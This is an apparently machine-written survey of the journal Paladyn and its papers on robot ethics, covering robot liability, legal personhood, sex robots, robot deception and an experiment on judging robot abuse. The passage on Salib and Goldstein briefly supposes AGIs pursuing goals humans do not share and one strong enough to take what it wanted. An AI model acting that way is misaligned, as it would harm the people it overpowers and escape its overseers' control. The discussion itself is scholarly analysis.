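# Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics, and its papers on robot ethics and robot rights

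## The journal, its scope and its standing

Paladyn is a peer-reviewed, open-access journal on robotics, software agents and artificial intelligence. Its publisher, De Gruyter Brill, runs it from Warsaw and dates its first issue to 1 March 2010. For most of its history its full title was *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics*, but by December 2025 the publisher had changed the subtitle to *Journal of Robotics, Intelligent Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of its papers describe robots, methods for controlling them, or how people respond to them. From 2018 to 2021 it also published papers on ethics, including arguments about whether robots could hold rights, an experiment on how people judge the abuse of a robot, and a description of GenEth, a program that helps ethicists derive general principles from example cases.

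Francesco Isgrò of the University of Naples Federico II is editor-in-chief. MDWiki's copy of the Wikipedia entry on *Paladyn* lists Gregor Schöner of Ruhr University Bochum in that post, but he is now an honorary editor. At least two referees read each research article, and at least three read each review article. Refereeing is single-blind, so the referees know who wrote a paper but its authors do not learn who refereed it. The managing editor, who works for De Gruyter, makes the final decision to accept a paper, whereas at many academic journals a scholar does. The editor-in-chief decides only in case of conflict.

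Since February 2025, authors have paid €1,050 for each accepted paper, up from €1,000. Readers pay nothing, and authors keep their copyright. Paladyn sets no word limit, which suits philosophers and lawyers. It requires manuscripts in LaTeX, which is probably less convenient for them because it is used mainly by mathematicians and engineers.

### The vocabulary of robot ethics

Roboethics deals with "the ethical aspects of the design, development and employment of intelligent ...", according to the guest editors of Paladyn's first roboethics collection in ISPR's *Call*, a 2017 call for papers reposted by the International Society for Presence Research. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that follow ethical principles in their own decisions. For example, whether a hospital should use a robot that reminds patients to take their pills, and who is responsible when it fails, are questions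 for roboethics. Writing the rule by which the robot decides when to tell a doctor that a patient has refused a pill is part of machine ethics.

Something has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a vase does not, although smashing the vase may still wrong its owner. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Some philosophers have wondered whether a robot might one day be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

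Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it as well as humans, without being thought able to suffer. A parliament could likewise make a robot a legal person for practical reasons, such as letting it own the insurance that compensates people it harms, without deciding its moral status. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the moral and legal status of intelligent machines among the problems for the 2040s to the end of the century, but Paladyn's contributors were already writing about it in 2018.

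### From behaving robots to "Ethics and Society"

The old subtitle had a fairly definite meaning. In an earlier statement of aims, which survives in an online directory of chatbots under the title *Paladyn Journal of Behavioral Robotics*, the editors addressed scientists "inspired by the analogy between robotic autonomy and human behavior". They wanted work on robots that learn, develop, evolve or swarm, on robot vision that borrows from the nervous system, and on human-robot interaction. MDWiki describes the scope more briefly as "neuronally and psychologically inspired robots and other behaving autonomous systems". Schöner's own contributions fit this scope well. In 2015 he co-wrote two papers for the journal, one on the dynamics of neural activation and one that used neural dynamics to parse sequences of actions.

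The earlier statement listed engineers, computer scientists, physicists, neuroscientists, psychologists and sociologists as the editors' intended readers, but did not mention philosophers or lawyers.

Paladyn's current statement of scope is no longer limited to robots with bodies. It includes virtual agents and machine learning in general, so long as an AI application adds to the understanding or development of intelligent behavior, agency or autonomy. The last of its five headings, "Ethics and Society", covers trustworthy AI, explainability, ethics in robotics and AI, and human-centered design. The scope does not mention moral status or legal personhood by name, but "ethics in robotics and AI" is broad enough to include them. The list of intended contributors has, if anything, become narrower. It includes engineers, computer scientists, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and "researchers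 in related fields", but no longer includes psychologists and sociologists.

The publisher is also looking for new editors with expertise in "nonlinear systems, modeling techniques, and engineering applications". A small minority of the people on the boards could handle an ethics paper, among them Fiorella Operto of the School of Robotics in Italy, who led the first roboethics collection, and Marcin Miłkowski, a philosopher of cognitive science at the Polish Academy of Sciences.

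The journal's subtitle had changed by 20 December 2025, but the publisher gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. dblp, a free computer science bibliography, lists every volume from 2010 to 2025 under the old name, *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics*, but bibliographies often lag behind publishers. The collections on ethics came out under the old subtitle, so the new scope cannot have prompted them.

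### How ethics came in

The journal's first volume, in 2010, showed no sign of an interest in robot ethics or robot rights. dblp's *Paladyn* (2010) lists 26 papers for that volume, two of them on snake robots and others on reinforcement learning, remotely operated brain surgery and a household robot that tidies rooms. A few were about people, including one in which Christoph Bartneck and four co-authors studied whether a robot's human likeness affects how embarrassed people feel in front of it. Ten years later, Bartneck co-wrote the journal's paper on the robot-abuse experiment with Merel Keijsers.

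The bibliography has another 84 titles from 2011 to 2015, and none of them mentions ethics, rights or law. Even so, the research was moving closer to vulnerable people, with papers on robots in therapy for autistic children, companions for old age, and attitudes to service robots in the home. dblp's *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics, Volume 8* (2017) includes a paper on building a supervised autonomous system for robot-enhanced therapy. Its 24 authors include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who has written extensively about the moral standing of robots. A title is only a rough guide to a paper's contents, and some of these papers may well include some brief discussion of ethics.

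For the 2017 call for papers, Operto's fellow guest editors were Raja Chatila (Pierre and Marie Curie University, Paris), Guido Nicolosi (University of Catania), George Bekey (University of Southern California) and Mariachiara Tallacchini (Catholic University of the Sacred Heart, Italy). Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who coined the word "roboethics", advised them. Contributors paid no fee. The editors suggested topics ranging from jobs and liability to surgery, weapons and noise from underwater robots. The list, as reproduced by ISPR, has no entry for the moral status of robots or for machine ethics.

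Authors wrote about those subjects anyway. In the title of the first paper to appear, Christopher Charles Santos-Lang asks whether moral consciousness is "above individual brains/robots". Takeshi Kimura wrote on the Buddhist philosophy of the roboticist Masahiro Mori, Woodrow Barfield on liability, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson on GenEth. Six of the 26 items in Paladyn's Volume 9, Issue 1 (2018) belong to this collection. The journal calls such a collection a topical issue or special issue, meaning a group of papers on one theme gathered by guest editors. It need not fill a whole issue, and in 2018 five sections shared a single one.

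Paladyn's *Volume 10, Issue 1* (2019) added four papers under "Topical Issue on Roboethics, Part II". The numbering then restarted with one paper under "Roboethics - Part I" in *Volume 11, Issue 1* (2020), followed by five under "Roboethics - Part II" in *Volume 12, Issue 1* (2021) and one under "Roboethics - Part III" in *Volume 14, Issue 1* (2023). There were most likely two runs, one in 2018 and 2019 and another from 2020 to 2023, but the journal's list of collections, *Past Special Issues*, has a single entry for roboethics. A reference to "Part II" needs a year because the label appears in both 2019 and 2021.

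The five headings cover 17 papers. One other collection, on love and sex with robots, has just as many by itself.

| Year | Items in the volume | Under a roboethics heading | In other collections with an ethical theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | 6 | none |
| 2019 | 34 | 4 | 6 on robots in therapy |
| 2020 | 32 | 1 | 17 on love and sex with robots, 6 on wearable robots |
| 2021 | 33 | 5 | none |
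| 2022 | 9 | none by title | none by title |
| 2023 | 28 | 1 | none |
| 2024 | 9 | none by title | none by title |

The 2020 volume is unusual because 24 of its 32 items belonged to collections with an ethical theme. Most of these came from the 4th International Congress on Love and Sex with Robots, which met in Brussels in July 2019. Marc Behrendt of the Université Libre de Bruxelles and Nicola Liberati of Shanghai Jiao Tong University edited the papers, with Adrian David Cheok and David Levy as advisory editors.

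Behrendt, Liberati and Levy each wrote one of the 17 papers in Paladyn's *Special Issue on Love and Sex with Robots*. According to a note in the issue, the "coordinating editors" took no part in reviewing their own articles. This presumably applied to Levy too, though he was an advisory editor. The arrangement addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but a smaller one remains because single-blind review let the referees see that the author was also an editor of the issue.

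The six papers in Paladyn's *Topical Issue on Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of Wearable Robots* cover exoskeletons and similar devices that support a person's movements. They grew out of a European research network with its own working group on ethical, legal and social questions. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga of Leiden University led the guest editors, who also included Heike Felzmann, Ann-Marie Hughes and Alexandra Kapeller. Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote two of the six papers and Kapeller a third. The issue has no note about who reviewed these papers, but that is weak evidence of anything, because the editors may have thought it too obvious to state.

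Paladyn's *Special Issue on Social Robots in Therapy* also grew out of a workshop, held in Chicago in March 2018. Its guest editors were Pablo Gómez Esteban (first author of the 2017 therapy paper), Daniel Hernández García, Hee Rin Lee and Pauline Chevalier. The journal asks authors who have already published a workshop paper in conference proceedings to revise it fully and lengthen it by at least 60 per cent.

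These headings are a poor measure of how much ethics the journal has printed. They include some papers that are mainly about other subjects. The collection on love and sex has a wearable touch sensor and a system that turns sexual arousal into sound, and two of the five "roboethics" papers of 2021 are, judging by their titles, about how a robot should approach a person and how an industrial arm should move around one. The headings also leave out papers on ethics. Bartneck and Keijsers's experiment appeared among the regular articles in 2020, and dblp's *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics, Volume 12* (2021) lists Henrik Skaug Sætra on deception by social robots, Oliver Bendel on love dolls and sex robots, and an agenda for research on people who trust robots too much, all under other headings.

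### After 2021

The journal printed 33 items in 2021, but dblp's *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics, Volume 13* lists only nine for 2022. Judging by their titles, none of the nine is about ethics. The closest is a psychological study of what makes people include a robot socially.

Part of the reason may be the journal's reliance on themed collections, which accounted for 99 of its 125 items between 2018 and 2021. What it published therefore depended heavily on what guest editors brought. For a few years several of them brought papers on ethics, and when their collections ended, little was left to replace them.

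Output recovered to 28 items in 2023, but the number of ethics papers did not. The only one that year was Jessica Barfield's, on discrimination against robots. Twenty of the 28 items came from one collection on robotics in smart industries and manufacturing, a theme its editors interpreted broadly. dblp's *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics, Volume 14* (2023) includes papers on a smart doorbell for the COVID-19 pandemic, on predicting heart disease, and on the vibration of pressure reducers. Output fell back to nine items in dblp's *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics, Volume 15* (2024). One compares labour law on artificial intelligence in Europe and Ukraine, a subject related to robot ethics, and another is a retraction of a paper on power quality from the smart-industry collection.

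On a generous count, two of the 46 items in three years are about ethics or law. The journal's scope statement includes "Ethics and Society", but it has published less on that subject lately than it did before.

### Citations and neighbouring journals

For 2024 Paladyn reports a CiteScore of 6.7. CiteScore is a measure from the publisher Elsevier, which takes the citations that a journal's papers from a four-year period received within that period and divides them by the number of papers:

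CiteScore 2024 = (citations in 2021–2024 to papers from 2021–2024) ÷ (number of papers from 2021–2024)

Paladyn published 79 items in those years. If Elsevier counted all of them, a score of 6.7 corresponds to roughly 530 citations, and a single paper with 100 citations would account for about 1.3 points. With so few papers, one or two highly cited ones can change the average substantially.

The score is even less useful for judging the journal's work on robot ethics. Its window opens in 2021, so it leaves out the papers from 2018 to 2020, which make up most of the ethics the journal has published: GenEth, the robot-abuse experiment and the whole collection on love and sex. It does include the smart-industry collection. The 6.7 mostly reflects citations of papers on other subjects, so it is a poor guide to how philosophers or lawyers regard Paladyn.

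The other two figures share this limitation because they are also based on recent papers. The Source Normalized Impact per Paper, which adjusts for differences in how heavily fields cite, was 0.992, where 1 is about average. The SCImago Journal Rank, which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals, was 0.483. None of these metrics distinguishes citations that adopt an argument from those that attack it, and a philosophy paper can collect many citations because its errors are useful to discuss. The reference lists of surveys on robot rights would be a better guide to Paladyn's influence on that debate.

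Where a journal is indexed also affects who finds it. The services that cover Paladyn include Scopus and two engineering databases, Ei Compendex and Inspec, but none is devoted to philosophy. Philosophers can still find the papers through Google Scholar and read them without a subscription.

The journal closest to Paladyn in subject is the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, which has kept publishing on ethics for longer. Its volume 13 (2021), as listed by dblp, opens with a group of papers on whether robots can improve human character. In that group, Robert Sparrow considers whether virtue and vice towards robots are asymmetrical, and Coeckelbergh applies virtue ethics to robots' moral standing. Keijsers published in the same issue, so the two journals share some contributors. Francesco Bianchini, Luisa Damiano, Edoardo Datteri and Pierluigi Graziani edited the journal's December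 2023 issue, *Experimental and Integrative Approaches to Robo-Ethics*. It has twelve items, including an introduction and a correction, whereas Paladyn published one roboethics paper that year.

Philosophers have their own journals, such as *Ethics and Information Technology*, where an author can assume that readers know the philosophical literature. In early 2024 it published a paper by Joris Graff on the limits of artificial moral agents. *Science and Engineering Ethics* covers the ethics of research and technology in general, with robots as one topic among many. *AI & Society* is broader still and much bigger. Springer Professional's *Issue 1/2024* (2024) lists 40 articles in one issue, with special sections on decolonial thought and on technology and the legal imagination. Paladyn has published fewer than 40 articles in every full year since 2018.

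*Frontiers in Robotics and AI* has the mix of subjects most like Paladyn's. It is mainly an engineering journal, and dblp's listing for *Frontiers in Robotics and AI, Volume 10* (2023) starts with visual navigation, electric vehicle brakes and robot-assisted walking training. Like Paladyn, it has published ethics papers in themed collections, including one in 2022 on whether robots should have moral and legal standing. That collection has the question in its title, while Paladyn's papers on it are scattered over several volumes and headings. De Gruyter has not made them easy to find, and the contents list on its page for the roboethics issue stops after Santos-Lang's paper.

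## Arguments about the moral and legal standing of robots

Most of Paladyn's papers on this subject are about wrongs done to people. Woodrow Barfield and David Levy write about people injured by robots, Marc Behrendt about people who lack intimacy, Jan Peter Bergen about the character of people who use sex robots, and Henrik Skaug Sætra about trust within society. Only Kamil Muzyka starts from machines that nobody would own. Christopher Santos-Lang questions whether the individual robot is the right thing to ask about.

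### Liability and legal personhood

Barfield's *Liability for Autonomous and Artificially Intelligent Robots* came out in August 2018 in Paladyn's first roboethics collection. Barfield is concerned that when a robot acts without human supervision and hurts someone, it may be hard to work out who was at fault. He reviews the two branches of law that a victim would normally rely on, negligence and product liability. In negligence, the victim has to show that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. In product liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective, often without proving that the maker was careless.

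An owner's fault and a product defect are both harder to prove when a robot goes on learning after its sale. A delivery robot might learn to cut a corner and knock over a cyclist, even though the owner followed the instructions and the maker tested it properly and sold it without any defect that an expert can now identify. The injured cyclist may then have nobody to sue. In this argument, the cyclist is the one who may be wronged, and the robot is only a cause of the injury.

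One proposed remedy is to make the robot a legal person. Mejia (2025) gives the usual reason in *Persona Ex Machina*: as machines become more autonomous, their actions are harder to attribute to owners and users, but ordinary liability rules do not apply to the machines because they are not persons. Personhood alone would not solve much, though. A judgment against a robot is worthless unless the robot has money, which would have to come from its owner or maker. A legislature could make them pay directly without making the robot a person. Personhood might even protect a maker by limiting its losses to what it had put into the robot's account.

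Pagallo (2018) argues in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal personhood with legal agenthood. A legal agent can act with legal effect for somebody else, such as by making a contract that binds its owner, without having rights of its own. Pagallo wants policymakers to take new forms of accountability for robots seriously, but he rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future. His distinction removes much of the practical case for personhood, since most of the commercial uses people have in mind need only agenthood.

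Levy expects robot accidents to overwhelm the courts, so he proposes requiring every owner to buy no-fault insurance, which pays the victim without anyone having to prove blame. Safer robots would cost less to insure, which would give makers a reason to improve them. He harshly criticizes a 2016 study for the European Parliament for noting that a user's error might have caused the damage. He says that, applied to a robot that assaults its user, this sounds too much like blaming the victim.

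Insurance deals well with compensation but doesn't address blame. Levy would treat even a sexual assault by a robot as an accident unless some human had clearly arranged it, and a maker who had ignored warnings might then face only a higher premium. Sætra (2021) is much stricter, holding in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that some human is always responsible for what a robot does. Even if nobody could have predicted the robot's behavior, he holds its designers responsible for making it unpredictable. This means someone is always morally responsible, but a court would still have to decide how much the producer, distributor and owner should each pay.

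### Rules for machines that nobody owns

Muzyka's *The basic rules for coexistence* (2020) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans in most kinds of thinking. He observes that most proposals for regulating robots deal with the liability of a producer or owner. Such rules treat the machine as property. An AGI that had the "proper capacity" and was not legally property would need another kind of law, and Muzyka explores whether metalaw could serve.

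Andrew Haley, an American space lawyer, originally proposed metalaw in the 1950s for meetings between humans and intelligent extraterrestrials. He adapted the golden rule to say that we should treat others as they want to be treated, since they may not want what we want. Metalaw suits Muzyka's purpose because it assumes the two sides are equals without requiring them to be alike, so an AGI could be wronged as well as a human.

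The analogy is weakest on the AGI's origins, because a company would have shaped its wants, while extraterrestrials would arrive with their own. A developer could easily satisfy Haley's rule by building a machine that wanted to work all day without pay. Metalaw would need another rule about which wants a maker may create, and it is hard to see how a principle designed for independent civilizations could provide one. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as the proper capacity, because that determines which machines stop being property.

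A more recent argument for AI rights avoids the question of capacity almost entirely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AGIs to pursue goals that humans do not share. They think existing law makes violent conflict more likely, because an AI that cannot own property or enforce agreements has little to gain from peace. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that both sides would gain more from repeated trade than from fighting.

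Salib and Goldstein want to protect humans, and their argument would apply even to an AI that felt nothing, provided it planned ahead and responded to incentives. Unlike Muzyka's argument, theirs faces the objection that the prospect of further trade might no longer restrain an AI that became strong enough to take what it wanted. The 2023 article *Legal Framework for the Coexistence of Humans and Conscious AI* is closer in spirit to Muzyka's work. It treats the emancipation of AI as inevitable and criticizes current regulation for sidelining four decades of work on AI personhood and rights.

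### Moral consciousness above the individual

In the five-page *Corporantia*, Santos-Lang (2018) challenges the assumption in most of these debates that moral consciousness occurs in individual brains or robots. He explores the alternative that it occurs at a higher level, presents evidence against the usual assumption and proposes a way to test it further.

For example, a hospital ward may notice that it is neglecting a patient because a nurse, a relative and a monitoring robot each pick up part of the problem, though none of them sees all of it. If moral awareness can belong to the ward, it makes little sense to ask whether the robot alone has it. An engineer who wanted to build ethical machines would also have to think about the groups they join, because testing one robot in a laboratory could miss what matters.

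A group can behave as if it were aware without the group itself experiencing anything. Companies keep promises and respond to criticism, but few people think that a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel. Behavioral evidence that groups make better moral decisions than individuals would therefore support a claim about group decision-making, but it would not be enough to show that groups are conscious.

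Semler (2025) argues that an entity can be a moral agent without consciousness, and she leaves room for agents that, unlike companies, have no conscious members. If she is right, a robot or a mixed team could be answerable for its actions whether or not Santos-Lang's thesis is true. It would not follow that anyone could wrong the robot or the team. Being a moral patient seems to require that things can go well or badly for the being itself, and neither Semler's argument nor Santos-Lang's establishes that for a robot.

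### Consent, compassion and the users of sex robots

The philosophical debate about sex robots began largely with whether a robot can consent, and whether sex with one that cannot is rape. Romy Eskens, in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* (2017), limits her answer to robots of the near future, which she thinks, unlike humans and animals, lack moral status. On that view, sex with them cannot violate them. Frank and Nyholm, in *Robot sex and consent* (2017), ask what would happen if the law recognized robots as "electronic persons". The law would then need some account of their consent.

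In *Some aspects of human consent to sex with robots*, the first paper listed in Paladyn's issue on love and sex, Levy asks how a robot could know whether a human consents. Here the human, rather than the robot, is the one who may be wronged. Levy has in mind robots a decade or two away that are at least as intelligent as most people, and his example is a male robot that approaches a woman.

Levy draws on three models of consent described by the legal scholar Michelle Anderson. Under the "no" model, the law presumes consent unless the woman refuses. Under the "yes" model, it presumes no consent unless she agrees by words or conduct, so the man can rely on body language, which men often misread. Anderson's own negotiation model requires the partners to talk before penetration, unless they know each other well enough to read each other's signals accurately. Levy adds that consent can be withdrawn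 partway through, so the robot would have to keep monitoring its partner.

Levy's technical proposal uses scripts, which AI researchers developed in the 1970s to represent familiar sequences of events. The standard example is a restaurant visit, in which the customer finds a table, orders and eats. Levy would extract a huge collection of sexual scripts from books and other media, have the robot learn from them what cues usually mean, and let it refine this knowledge with each partner. He believes such a robot would eventually avoid mistaking a no for a yes.

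In one of Levy's own examples, a script that researchers built from survey answers, the woman protests verbally and then physically, the man persuades her, and she nods or says "Okay". A robot that learned from many scripts like this would learn that protest is a step towards agreement. Levy suggests choosing the sources carefully or having people check every script, but checking by hand is hardly practical for a collection as large as he wants. He also reports the communication researcher Katlyn Gangi's concern that people who rely on scripts can miss signs that their partner does not consent. A robot that asked, and stopped if the answer was unclear, would need to infer much less. Levy likes Anderson's negotiation model, which suggests this approach, but he puts most of his effort into prediction.

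Behrendt's *The moral case for sexbots* is about a different possible victim, the person a ban would deprive. He argues, roughly, that lack of intimacy causes real suffering, that some people, including some disabled people, have little chance of finding a partner, and that sex robots would relieve part of that suffering. In his view, nobody has produced hard evidence that the robots would cause serious harm, so society should permit them, and doing so might even promote what he calls sexual justice. He regards present sex robots as objects without sentience, so they have no claim to weigh against the user's.

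He fairly criticizes opponents for writing that sex robots *will* increase violence when they can only know that the robots might. He also cites the philosopher Ruwen Ogien on Japan, where sex crimes did not rise between 1972 and 1995 as pornography became more widely available. But a national trend has many causes, and evidence about pornography may not apply to sex robots.

Behrendt is less demanding about evidence for his own side. He argues that sex robots must fill an emotional gap because otherwise they would not exist, but sales show only that people want the robots, not that the robots make them less lonely. He spends many pages on the political motives of feminist critics, but even if he is right about those motives, the robots could still do harm. His appeal to compassion supports allowing adults to use sex robots much more strongly than it supports the idea that society owes people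 access to them.

Bergen takes the critics' worry more seriously. In *Love(rs) in the making* (2020), he reconstructs the objections of the Campaign Against Sex Robots as an "argument from moral degradation", according to which using these robots may erode a person's empathy and so change them as a sexual and moral subject. The user is harmed first and, having become worse at recognizing other people, may then wrong them.

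Bergen examines this through the work of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom a person becomes a responsible subject by encountering another who is irreducibly different, a quality philosophers call "alterity". Bergen finds that sex robots encourage users to relate to them as an other of some kind. Writers on robot ethics had already borrowed from Levinas, but Bergen thinks their versions mostly fail for sex, where otherness and responsibility are connected differently. In Levinas's account of erotic love, a person can enjoy another in a way that is compatible with responsibility, and Bergen contrasts this with the enjoyment that current sex robots encourage. He suggests that designers could use the contrast to build robots that avoid some of the campaign's concerns.

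It is a more constructive response than either a ban or Behrendt's dismissal, but the design problem is difficult. An obvious way to make a robot seem more like an independent other is to let it refuse. Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots rape and representation* (2017) that building a realistic female robot that can refuse, so that users can act out rape, would be unethical because it might increase the rate of rape, expresses disrespect for women, and shows a serious defect of character. He finds refusal problematic even when the designer means well, because some users are likely to override it. Sparrow recognizes that a robot that always agrees also has problems, so adding or removing a capacity to refuse will not solve the design problem.

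### The indirect argument

Bergen's reconstruction and part of Sparrow's case belong to a family of arguments that goes back to Kant. Kant thought that people have no duties to animals themselves, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in dealing with humans. The version for robots, which this report calls the indirect argument, can be set out like this:

1. People respond to some robots much as they respond to humans or animals.
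2. Because of this, people who treat such robots cruelly become more likely to treat humans cruelly.
3. People have a duty to avoid making themselves more likely to wrong other humans.
4. So people have a moral reason to treat such robots well, even if the robots feel nothing.

The second premise is empirical and most needs support. Because it is a claim about change over time, testing it requires evidence on whether abusing a robot changes how the same person later treats people. Finding that cruel people also mistreat robots, or that onlookers find the abuse of a robot distasteful, is not enough. Abusing a robot could also make people treat others better if the robot served as a harmless outlet, or it could have no effect because most users keep their treatment of robots and people separate, as Behrendt expects. Sparrow's argument depends less on this premise than Bergen's because two of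 his three reasons, disrespect and bad character, would still apply if the rate of rape did not change.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is about how people should behave, and getting from there to robot rights takes a further step. Tobias Flattery examines that step in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023). He sets out the argument's empirical and philosophical assumptions and defends it against several earlier objections. He then raises a new objection, that if lifelike robots risk making people treat one another worse, those who accept the argument have some reason to resist building the robots that would qualify for rights. Flattery thinks this concern can be partly answered but not dismissed.

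This objection seems to me the most damaging, since a society can avoid the risk more simply by making fewer such robots than by protecting them by law. A defender could reply that lifelike robots have benefits, such as in therapy, and that companies will build them anyway. This reply has some force, but it is a better argument for rules on particular uses than for a general right. Kathleen Richardson, the anthropologist who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, already combined a fear of lost empathy with hostility to robot rights. In *Sex Robot Matters* she notes the claim that protecting humanlike robots promotes human empathy, but she starts from human slavery and the treatment of people as property.

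### Deception and trust among people

Sætra also argues from how people deal with robots to how they deal with one another, but he blames the people who make and deploy robots. He counts any action that misleads someone as deception, even if no one intended it. Here he follows Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), who focus on the deceived rather than the deceiver and hold that deception by social robots is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Strictly speaking, he says, robots cannot deceive; humans use them to deceive, much as they might use elaborate costumes.

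John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes three forms of robotic deception. A robot may mislead someone about the outside world, for example by lying about tomorrow's weather. It may signal a capacity it lacks, such as sadness when it delivers bad news. Or it may hide a capacity it has, as when it turns its head away while its sensors keep recording. Danaher thinks hiding a capacity is the most worrying form and feigning one is usually harmless. Sætra replies that the two are hard to separate, since a robot that feigns empathy also conceals its lack of empathy. Sætra is right about the logic, but there still seems to be a practical difference between a robot that looks sad and one that secretly films people.

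Sætra is most interested in what he calls partial deception, in which people know they are dealing with a robot but cannot help responding as if it were alive. He describes two ways this and other deception could damage trust. In the first, people who have trusted and been betrayed become less willing to trust again, and the change can spread within a generation. In the second, deception gives an advantage to people who are less sensitive to social cues, so cultural and evolutionary pressures favor distrust. This would be much slower, but it could happen without anyone noticing the deception.

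Both routes have gaps. The first requires people to feel betrayed and then to generalize from robots to humans. Someone who knew all along that the robot was a machine may not feel betrayed, and people might learn to distrust only robots. The second would require robots to affect people's success in life, or even how many children they have, for a very long time. Sætra calls for empirical research on whether trust in robots and trust among people are connected. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, including Sætra, addresses the opposite problem and points out how little research exists on what happens when people trust robots too much.

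His remedies are regulation, ethical conduct by producers and public education. He does not expect the industry to regulate itself, because designers gain from robots that people like and trust. Education may be the most practical of the three, but it is in tension with his first route, because people who can learn to discount a robot's smile can probably do so without discounting another person's.

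The indirect argument is also in tension with Sætra's. A robot that cries out when someone kicks it may discourage cruelty, but on Sætra's account the cry is deceptive.

### Müller's objection to robot rights

In *Is It Time for Robot Rights?* (2021), Vincent Müller criticizes philosophers who think robots could deserve rights of their own without anyone first showing that they are conscious. One of his targets is the relational approach of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, which holds that a being's moral standing depends on how people relate to it rather than on its properties. Another is Danaher's ethical behaviorism, which holds that people should judge moral status by outward behavior because they have no direct access to anyone's inner life. Müller considers these proposals unmotivated and their consequences highly problematic. He sees no reason to give robots rights without a theory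 of moral status whose criteria they meet.

Awkwardly, the relational approach seems to imply that people nobody cares about would lose standing, while a much-loved toy would gain it. Its defenders can answer that the powerful have often used tests based on properties to exclude other humans. But those exclusions were wrong largely because the excluded people had the relevant properties, and it is hard to say this without relying on properties.

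Behaviorism is harder to dismiss because everyone infers other people's feelings from what they do, so a behaviorist can fairly ask why a robot that behaves the same way should be treated differently. Sætra's paper, though about trust, contains a good answer: designers have commercial reasons to make robots display feelings that the robots lack. Unlike a dog's expression of pain, a robot's may have been installed to please customers, which would make it poor evidence that the robot feels pain.

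Müller's objection does not refute the indirect argument, because that argument does not depend on robots having moral status. It also does not rule out that Muzyka's AGI could be more than property because of its capacities. But to answer Müller, Muzyka would have to explain which capacities matter and how anyone could tell that a machine had them.

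## Studies of how people judge and work with robots

Several of these arguments depend on claims about how people respond to robots, and Paladyn has also published studies that measure those responses. The study most relevant to the debate on robots' standing compares how people judge the abuse of a robot with how they judge the abuse of a human.

### The same abuse with two victims

For *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) had footage of the same scenes with a human victim and with a robot victim. The scenes came from a video that the special-effects company Corridor Digital published in June 2019, in which people torment Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, until it turns on them. The robot was computer-generated, but an actor had performed all its movements, and Corridor Digital gave the researchers the footage of the actor too.

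They cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them, up to three people abuse the victim. Three of these contain only verbal abuse, such as "You are completely useless!", and the rest range from taunts and kicks to gunfire. In the last two, the victim fights back, first by snatching away a hockey stick and later by hitting and kicking.

Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each person either the human or the robot version. After every clip, viewers rated the behavior on four seven-point scales. The first measured how acceptable it was, from "forbidden" (1) through "unacceptable", "frowned upon" and "discretionary" (4) to "required" (7). The others measured how violent it was, how far the person or robot intended harm, and how abusive it was. The researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found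 it unrealistic, leaving 59 viewers of the human version and 68 of the robot version.

| Average acceptability (1–7) | Human victim | Robot victim | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the victim, 127 viewers | 2.40 | 2.53 | 0.275 |
| Abuse of the victim, all 166 viewers | 2.41 | 2.61 | 0.076 |
| Victim fighting back, 127 viewers | 3.74 | 2.99 | 0.003 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of victim had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, viewers did not judge the two kinds of abuse differently, but they did judge the robot more harshly than the human for fighting back. Bartneck and Keijsers had expected no difference in either case.

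They used a mediation analysis, which checks whether one thing affects another through a third, and found that the robot's retaliation seemed less acceptable than the human's mostly because it seemed more abusive. Viewers rated the robot's retaliation about 1.1 points more abusive, although the movements were identical, and the more abusive they found it, the less acceptable they thought it was. Among viewers who gave the same abusiveness rating, the gap in acceptability shrank from 0.74 points to 0.19, which could easily be chance.

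This explains less than it appears to, because viewers gave both ratings at the same time and "abusive" is already a word of moral criticism. Someone who decided that the robot was wrong to hit back would probably also call it abusive, which would produce the same ratings. It is also unclear why the same kick would look more abusive coming from a robot.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may want to protect robots without granting them a right of self-defense, as many people do with animals. They cite interviews by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt a robot, but fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it. They also suggest that people may expect robots to be more rational than humans, or may have learned from films to fear them. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted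 service scenarios* (2024) similarly found that participants judged rude robots more negatively than people who were rude to robots. One participant reasoned that because robots have no feelings, they should stay polite even to a rude human.

Viewers may have condemned the abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike or, as Sparrow has argued, because of what abuse reveals about the abuser. Bartneck and Keijsers prefer the first explanation because viewers judged the human and the robot differently once the victim fought back. That is a weak reason, since viewers of the last two clips had to judge the victim's own conduct. A viewer could condemn bullies for their cruelty, whoever the victim is, and still consistently think that a machine without feelings has no excuse for hitting people.

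### Why the result does not show equal judgment

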